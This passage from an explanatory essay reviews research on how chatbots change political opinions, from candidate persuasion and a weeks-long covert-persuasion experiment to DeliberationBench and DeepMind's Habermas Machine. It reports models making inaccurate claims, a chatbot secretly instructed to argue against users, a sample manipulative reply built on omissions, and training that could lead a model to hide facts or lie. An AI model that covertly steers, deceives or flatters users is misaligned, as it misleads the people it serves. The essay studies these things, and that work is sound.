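5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 and 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

So the number of inaccurate claims rose from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

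The inaccuracies don't appear to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones. If that is right, a developer could remove much of the false material without making the model less convincing. That would help anyone who wants to inform people, but an unscrupulous campaign would have little reason to do it.

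### Preferences between candidates

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about rail fares. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates.

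In the United States, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the typical effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot probably had less new information to give them.

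Costello and colleagues note that the models became far less persuasive in the Canadian and Polish experiments when the researchers stopped them from using factual claims. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A right-wing campaign that used such a model would therefore expose its voters to more errors, and so would any neutral service that asked one model to write the case for each side without checking both.

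A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote, because most Trump voters who warm slightly to Harris still vote for Trump.

### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that nobody has told to take a side. Yujin Potter and colleagues published early evidence about such chatbots in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). In a simulated vote, 18 models all favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The researchers then had 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates with one of three models over five exchanges. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although none of the models had instructions to support him.

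This is a striking change, but it comes from comparing people before and after a chat. Five rounds of thinking about the candidates might have changed some participants' views even if the model had been neutral. The models are also old, and developers have since worked on even-handedness, so the figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

Newer tests of ordinary chatbots measure other things, such as the gain in political knowledge in the British study that Ceron and colleagues cite. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the material depended mainly on prior factors, such as whether they accepted the scientific consensus and how well they knew ChatGPT. These results are correlations and can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. So the evidence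 is much better on what a chatbot can do when someone uses it to persuade than on what it does by default.

### Whether it helps that the speaker is an AI

People may listen to an AI when they would stop listening to a political opponent. Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala at Stanford, with Adam Duhachek, reported in 2025 that people were more open to an argument against their own view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. Participants tended to see the AI as better informed and less intent on persuading them.

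But that openness doesn't seem to explain the changes in belief. In the experiments in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), belief fell even when participants thought the AI was a human. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. Trust in AI helps somewhat, but the conversations still lowered belief by more than 10 points among people with relatively little trust.

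The results can be reconciled if a label affects whether people are willing to hear an argument and its content affects whether they accept it. Researchers in the conspiracy experiments had recruited participants and given them a reason to keep reading, so willingness to listen hardly mattered. It could matter more when someone is deciding whether to open a link. Once a conversation starts, AI's main advantage is probably that it can quickly produce a relevant fact on almost any subject. This may also explain why *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI did better than skilled people at the same task.

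Openness to an AI is useful only when the AI is right. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the chatbot's answers made people more sceptical.

### From paid experiments to ordinary use

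Nearly all these studies share a design that favours persuasion. Researchers pay people to discuss a subject with an AI, which has their attention for several minutes. Nobody argues back, and participants report their opinions moments later. Outside a study, people can change the subject or close the chat.

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other usual features, and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups for eight more weeks. For one group, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the chatbot without those instructions, and some of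 them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

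One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. A standard calculation estimates the effect on those the instructions did reach. It divides the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received a persuasive message, which was 51 percentage points:

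0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the mentions isn't the whole explanation. They were also brief. The median was 54 words about basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing mention is too short to include the many facts that seem to make these systems persuasive.

The comparison exaggerates the gap because people gave their opinions minutes after the open conversation but often weeks after the last secret one. Among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to follow its secret instructions within a day of the final survey, the instructions had an effect of about 0.10. People were in this group because of what they chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive, but it fits the fading of effects that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

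People in the secretly persuaded group were also a little more likely to call the chatbot biased and a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues cite other research finding that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade people more but also make them more suspicious. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

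The researchers made persuasion easier than it would normally be by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, the model had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which made persuasion harder. A chatbot that slanted its choice of sources might also change beliefs more than one that slipped in an argument.

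The 2026 midterms provided some evidence of how often chatbots have a chance to persuade voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September, which found that about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 percent of conversations were about the midterms. These are shares of conversations rather than of people, and someone who asks once about a local race could still be influenced. Nobody has yet published an experiment that traces midterm votes to chatbot conversations.

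As a rough calculation, suppose that 8 percent of voters used chatbots for election information, the share Van Green found among all adults, and that the conversations moved 5 in every 100 of these users to the same candidate. That candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.08 × 5, or 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Both assumptions are on the high side, since different chatbots would be unlikely to all favor the same candidate. But a campaign could also reach voters who don't ask chatbots about the election by starting the conversation itself, for instance by text message.

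Opposing campaigns would reduce the effect further. In the experiments on candidates, each person heard from only one advocate, whereas a real voter also hears from the other side, and the conspiracy experiments show that a second conversation can undo the effect of the first. People's answers on an attitude scale also don't always predict what they do, although Hackenburg and others later reported in *AI can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that the influence can extend to behaviour.

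### Why a changed belief may not be a better one

In the policy experiments, the researchers chose stances from both the left and the right, and the models moved people towards both. Where two stances contradict each other, at most one can be correct, so the size of the shift can't measure a stance's merit. The same is true of factual claims, since the conspiracy experiments raised and lowered belief by similar amounts.

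For a factual claim, the squared gap behind the Brier score shows whether a person has become more accurate. Take someone whose confidence in a theory falls from 80 to 65 percent, about the average change in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*:

| The theory is | Squared gap before | Squared gap after |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.80² = 0.64 | 0.65² = 0.42 |
| True | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.35² = 0.12 |

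A 15-point drop in belief makes a person more accurate only if the theory is false. Some conspiracies have been real, and a model instructed to argue against whatever a person believes would argue against those too, which could make the person less accurate. The drop in the 2024 study counts as an improvement because most popular conspiracy theories are false and a fact-checker found the AI's claims sound, not because the drop was large.

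People can move towards the truth without getting better at judging claims. Those who gave up a conspiracy theory because of evidence presumably learned something, but other participants accepted invented evidence just as readily. Someone who has only learned to believe a fluent chatbot will be right only when the chatbot is. A more demanding experiment would have the AI argue about a mix of true and false claims, then test whether people had become better at telling them apart. Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 debates came close to this, since it scored people on whether they reached the correct answer.

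No such score exists for opinions on basic income, abortion or which of two candidates to vote for. Researchers can check whether people learned accurate facts about the policy and whether they can explain the case against their new opinion. If neither is true, a 10-point shift in opinion is evidence only that the conversation was persuasive. If both are true, people are better informed, but whether their new opinion is better still depends on values, which researchers can't score.

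## Fair and unfair ways for an AI to change minds

A chatbot can move two people ten points on the same question, one by pointing out a fact she had overlooked and the other by flattering him. So even where researchers can't score the new opinions, they can ask how the chatbot changed them.

### Four replies about the voting age

Suppose someone in Britain asks a chatbot whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote in general elections. Here are four possible replies:

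- Informing: Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and Scotland did the same for its own parliament in 2015. In Vienna's 2010 election, 16- and 17-year-olds were more likely to vote than people aged 18 to 20. Researchers disagree about how well such young voters understand their choices.
- Arguing: I would lower it. Sixteen-year-olds will live with today's decisions for longer than most voters, and people who say they know too little never propose testing adults. The best objection is that most other adult rights begin at 18, but I don't think that is enough.
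- Mediating: You and your father both want voters to know what they are choosing between. You disagree about whether most 16-year-olds do. Would a trial in local elections change either of your minds?
- Manipulating: At 16 you can join the army, and you can owe income tax. How can anyone say you are too young to vote?

In the informing reply, the AI leaves the conclusion to the reader. In the arguing reply, it openly takes a side and includes an objection the reader can weigh. In the mediating reply, it assumes the user has described a family quarrel and looks for what the two people have in common and what might resolve their remaining disagreement.

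The manipulative reply contains no false statement, but it leaves out relevant facts. Army recruits under 18 need a parent's consent, and the army doesn't send them to fight. Income tax has no minimum age, so an eight-year-old actor can owe it too. These facts make the comparison much weaker, so the reply works best on readers who don't know them.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes three common worries about AI influence: that it might tilt politics towards one side, that it might have no connection to the truth, and that it might deceive people or bypass their reasoning. A reply can raise one of these worries without the others. For example, the line about the army would mislead people even if votes at 16 were an excellent idea. But if the user had asked for a slogan for a school debate, the same line would be ordinary advocacy, because nobody expects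 a slogan to be a full account.

### Why leaving opinions unchanged is the wrong aim

A developer who feared manipulation might try to build a chatbot that never changes anyone's opinion. Stray explains how this could work. People would discuss an election with the model, the developer would measure how far their voting intentions shifted, and training would adjust the model to reduce the shift. After many repetitions, the model would have almost no effect on those intentions.

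The trouble is that this training penalizes good and bad reasons for changing one's mind equally. In its simplest form, the penalty is

penalty = |opinion after − opinion before|

A man might give votes at 16 a rating of 30 out of 100 because he assumes that hardly any 16-year-olds would turn out. If the figures from Vienna would move him to 40, the model would lose 10 points by mentioning them and could avoid the loss by leaving them out. If he began to doubt his assumption on his own, the model could reduce its penalty by talking him out of the doubt. Stray concludes that such a model would hide information, argue against the user or even lie. He compares this to a problem that AI safety researchers discussed in 2016, in which a robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings also tries to stop other people from changing them.

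Penalizing the average shift across many users, so that moves in opposite directions cancel out, would be no better. A model could get a perfect score by making supporters and opponents equally more certain of their views. To score well on a question where the evidence favours one side, it would have to withhold some of that evidence, which is false balance again.

This argument applies to training a model to have no effect on people's beliefs. It doesn't rule out telling a model not to try to persuade, which is much milder. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a model told only to inform people still changed their beliefs.

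### Habermas and the better argument

Stray looks for an alternative in the work of Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher who thought that people in a discussion should yield only to "the unforced force of the better argument". By this standard, the shift towards Joe Biden that Potter and colleagues measured isn't proof of bias. The shift may even be desirable if good arguments caused it, but it isn't acceptable if the chatbots left out important facts or perspectives.

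The rule against changing opinions can exclude the best reply and allow the worst. The reply about the army misleads both supporters and opponents of votes at 16, but it breaks the rule only if it changes an opponent's mind. The informing reply breaks the rule whenever the figures from Vienna change somebody's mind.

Habermas's standard gives a better answer, but only if applied carefully. The army reply contains no threats or lies, and its reader would probably say that an argument had persuaded them. But an argument is better only in comparison with others, and in Habermas's ideal discussion anyone affected can raise an objection. A former recruit could have pointed out that his mother had to sign the form, and the army reply succeeds partly because nobody like him is in the conversation.

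Researchers could measure how much of a reply's persuasive effect comes from what it omits. One group would read the selective reply and another the full account, including the facts about consent and combat. If the selective reply moved people by 8 points and the full one by 2, most of the shift would be due to what the chatbot left out. No reply can include everything, but the omissions that matter most are facts that undercut the argument the chatbot has just made. People on the other side are the most likely to notice these, so it makes sense to ask both sides whether they approve of an answer.

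### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Since some changes of mind are desirable, a useful test would compare a chatbot's influence with the change that careful thought would produce. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that change from deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again.

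DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. They cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform and the behaviour of AI chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models from 2025. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. All participants rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

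Across the proposals, conversations about the topic tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The pattern held for both the political proposals and the ones about chatbots, and within each party, but it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others and gave GPT-5 notably low ratings.

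The chatbot conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican essentially unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots are more sycophantic than a room of people with opposing views, but they haven't tested this.

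One objection is that deliberating citizens can also be wrong. They depend on the experts who choose the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint. If Fishkin had held a poll about stomach ulcers in 1984, the leading specialists would probably have led participants to blame stress. A chatbot that told users about the new bacterial theory, which was correct, would have moved them the other way and scored badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could sometimes be a better influence than a poll.

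Agreement with a poll doesn't show that a chatbot used fair methods, either. If a poll had moved people towards votes at 16, the reply about the army would push them in the same direction. A model might also have learned a poll's conclusions from news reports in its training text. For such reasons the benchmark would make a poor training target, and its creators advise against using it as one. It is more useful for spotting possible problems. When a chatbot and a poll move people in opposite directions, somebody should find out why, especially if the chatbot's direction would benefit the company that makes it. About half of the proposals concern how chatbots should behave, so companies have a stake in some of the answers.

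### Reducing hostility

People can also become less hostile to their opponents without agreeing with them. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arguing with a chatbot has this effect. The study had 527 American participants and covered subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most participants argued with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which played an outspoken acquaintance at a party. Some defended their own view while the chatbot argued the opposing one, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for or against their own view without AI.

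Letting the chatbot supply the opposing case worked better than making people supply it themselves. Among participants who defended their own view, those with a chatbot became less polarized than the essay writers. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations for affective polarization, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.43 for opinions on the issue. The chatbot group also reported understanding the other side's perspective better.

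Among people assigned to argue against their own view, those who used the chatbot reported 0.53 standard deviations less understanding of the other side's perspective in the short term than those who wrote the same kind of essay alone. Zhu and colleagues think that hearing a well-informed chatbot defend their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. The chatbot did less harm when it was collaborative rather than combative. About 17 percent of people with this assignment didn't argue against their own view at all, which probably weakened the measured effects.

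Two weeks later, the drop in hostility had disappeared. People who had argued against their own view had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general, but this result was exploratory, and the comparison group included only ten essay writers. Chatting also differs from writing an essay in ways that have nothing to do with AI, so a live conversation with a person might have worked as well as the chatbot or better.

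In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that played a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares three versions of the chatbot with one that played a supporter of the participant's own party and agreed with them. At the start, participants felt an average of 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other, on a 100-point scale.

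| Chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | Cooler feelings towards their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The last effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. Participants' own views on the issue didn't noticeably change in any version. In the first two versions, they came to see the parties as closer together on the issue. A month later, almost all the effects were gone. People were less satisfied with every version in the table than with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, so few would probably choose such conversations.

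It isn't clear that having a chatbot play a member of the other party is a fair way to reduce hostility. A chatbot that plays a Republican who opposes tariffs is no evidence that real Republicans oppose them. If people overestimate how far apart the parties are, the conversation may correct a mistake, but it would have the same effect if their estimate were accurate. A chatbot could avoid this problem by using a real survey to report what share of the other party agrees with the user, though that would probably be less vivid.

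### Opinion change and learning

An agreeable chatbot may make people more pleasant to talk to, while a disagreeable one makes them more likely to reconsider their views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of chatbot in an experiment with 83 students. Each student discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person who disagreed with them.

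| Chatbot | Changed their stated position | Later remarks that agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Gave arguments for and against the student's view | 31% | 39% |
| Always opposed the student | 59% | 31% |
| Always supported the student | 33% | 49% |

Students trusted the opposing chatbot least but often praised its reasoning. After talking to it, they paid more attention to the quality of the other person's arguments. Students who had used the supportive chatbot were more likely to describe that person as friendly.

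The opposing chatbot argued against whatever students said, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the claim in opposite directions. The 59 percent is therefore not a sign that it led students to a better answer. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change. The study was small, covered one topic and used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The person was a research assistant with a script, who always disagreed at first and then worked towards a consensus.

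Checking what people learn from a conversation is a more direct test of whether it helps. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as making students wear school uniforms. The participants then researched it with either a search engine or a chatbot and listed arguments again. Chatbot users named 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' explanations of their own opinions also scored almost the same for coherence and for covering more than one perspective. The researchers had expected chatbot users to do worse on both measures.

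Chatbot users spent nearly eight minutes on the task, compared with about five and a half for search users, so they learned no more per minute and possibly less. Yu and colleagues also cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from language models gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. Counting new arguments may miss this, because someone can copy three arguments from a chatbot's list without being able to answer an objection to any of them. The topics were also old debates that most participants already knew something about, and a chatbot might help more, or mislead more, on a new one.

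### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

All these experiments involve one person and a chatbot. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for groups, which it called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works. Groups of about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question takes about 15 minutes:

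1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the top statements.
4. The people rank the selected statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
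5. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way. The people rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The simulated election in the third step favours statements that many people can accept over those that a few people love. Suppose the three candidate statements are to lower the voting age for all elections (A), to try this in local elections first (B), and to keep the age at 18 (C).

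| Predicted ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |

B is only one person's favourite, but three of the five prefer it to A, and three prefer it to C. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, gives the Schulze method as an example of how to count the votes. Under that method, a candidate that beats every other one head to head always wins, so B would win.

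This doesn't protect a minority by itself. If the person who prefers B had ranked A first, A would beat both alternatives three to two, and the two opponents would get the statement they liked least. They would then have to rely on the critiques to change it.

### Results from 5,734 people in Britain

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment with 439 people, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside readers also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that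 the machine can replace an experienced mediator.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time, and a separate experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw it later. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, and the original statements gave their opinions proportional weight. The revisions raised that weight to 36 percent, so people who objected got some of what they wanted.

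Groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The system seems to have nudged groups towards agreement without overwhelming the people who disagreed.

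The team then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. On five of nine questions, opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions about Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts, but this doesn't show that the new opinions were better informed. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a falsehood that everybody in a group believes may appear in their common statement.

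### Agreement on a text and agreement between people

A group can endorse a statement without resolving its disagreement. In a debate about the voting age, nearly everybody could accept "Young people should have a say in decisions that affect their future", including people who would never let a 16-year-old vote. When a system selects statements that people will endorse, sentences like this have some advantage. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a system produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe as arguing that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus.

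Defenders of the system reasonably reply that common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe it. A group statement can therefore include both what the members agree about and what they disagree about, which gives them an agenda for their next meeting. That would be a good use of the system, but it is optimized for endorsement, and a frank description of a conflict may not get the most. A designer could check this separately by asking each member afterwards what the group still disagrees about and whether the statement makes that clear.

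The other main criticism is that the machine replaces conversation. Participants write opinions, rank texts and criticize a draft, but they never talk to one another. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that this reduces people to a secondary role. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues more broadly against treating the problems of democracy as technical ones.

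The experiments can't show whether conversation would have worked better than mediation. Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't rise. But these people couldn't reply to or question one another, so the result shows only that mediation works better than reading other people's opinions. Deliberative polls, where people do talk, narrowed the gap between the American parties, while the chatbot conversations in DeliberationBench did not. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that other people may contribute something a chatbot conversation lacks.

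*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that people who never meet may build less trust, empathy and reciprocity, which could make a policy harder to carry out. But people who write alone may be more candid, and participants almost never reported pressure to adopt a particular view. Participants could, however, exaggerate their objections to pull the statement towards their side. The experiments gave them little reason to do so, but a real dispute over money or land would give them more.

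One compromise is for a human facilitator to use the machine's drafts in a meeting, so that people still argue face to face about whether the text is right. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Its reason is that even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many will take part. Using representatives would save a great deal of time, but people would no longer hear the arguments themselves. If their representatives reached a compromise on the voting age, the parents and teenagers affected by it might understand each other no better than before.
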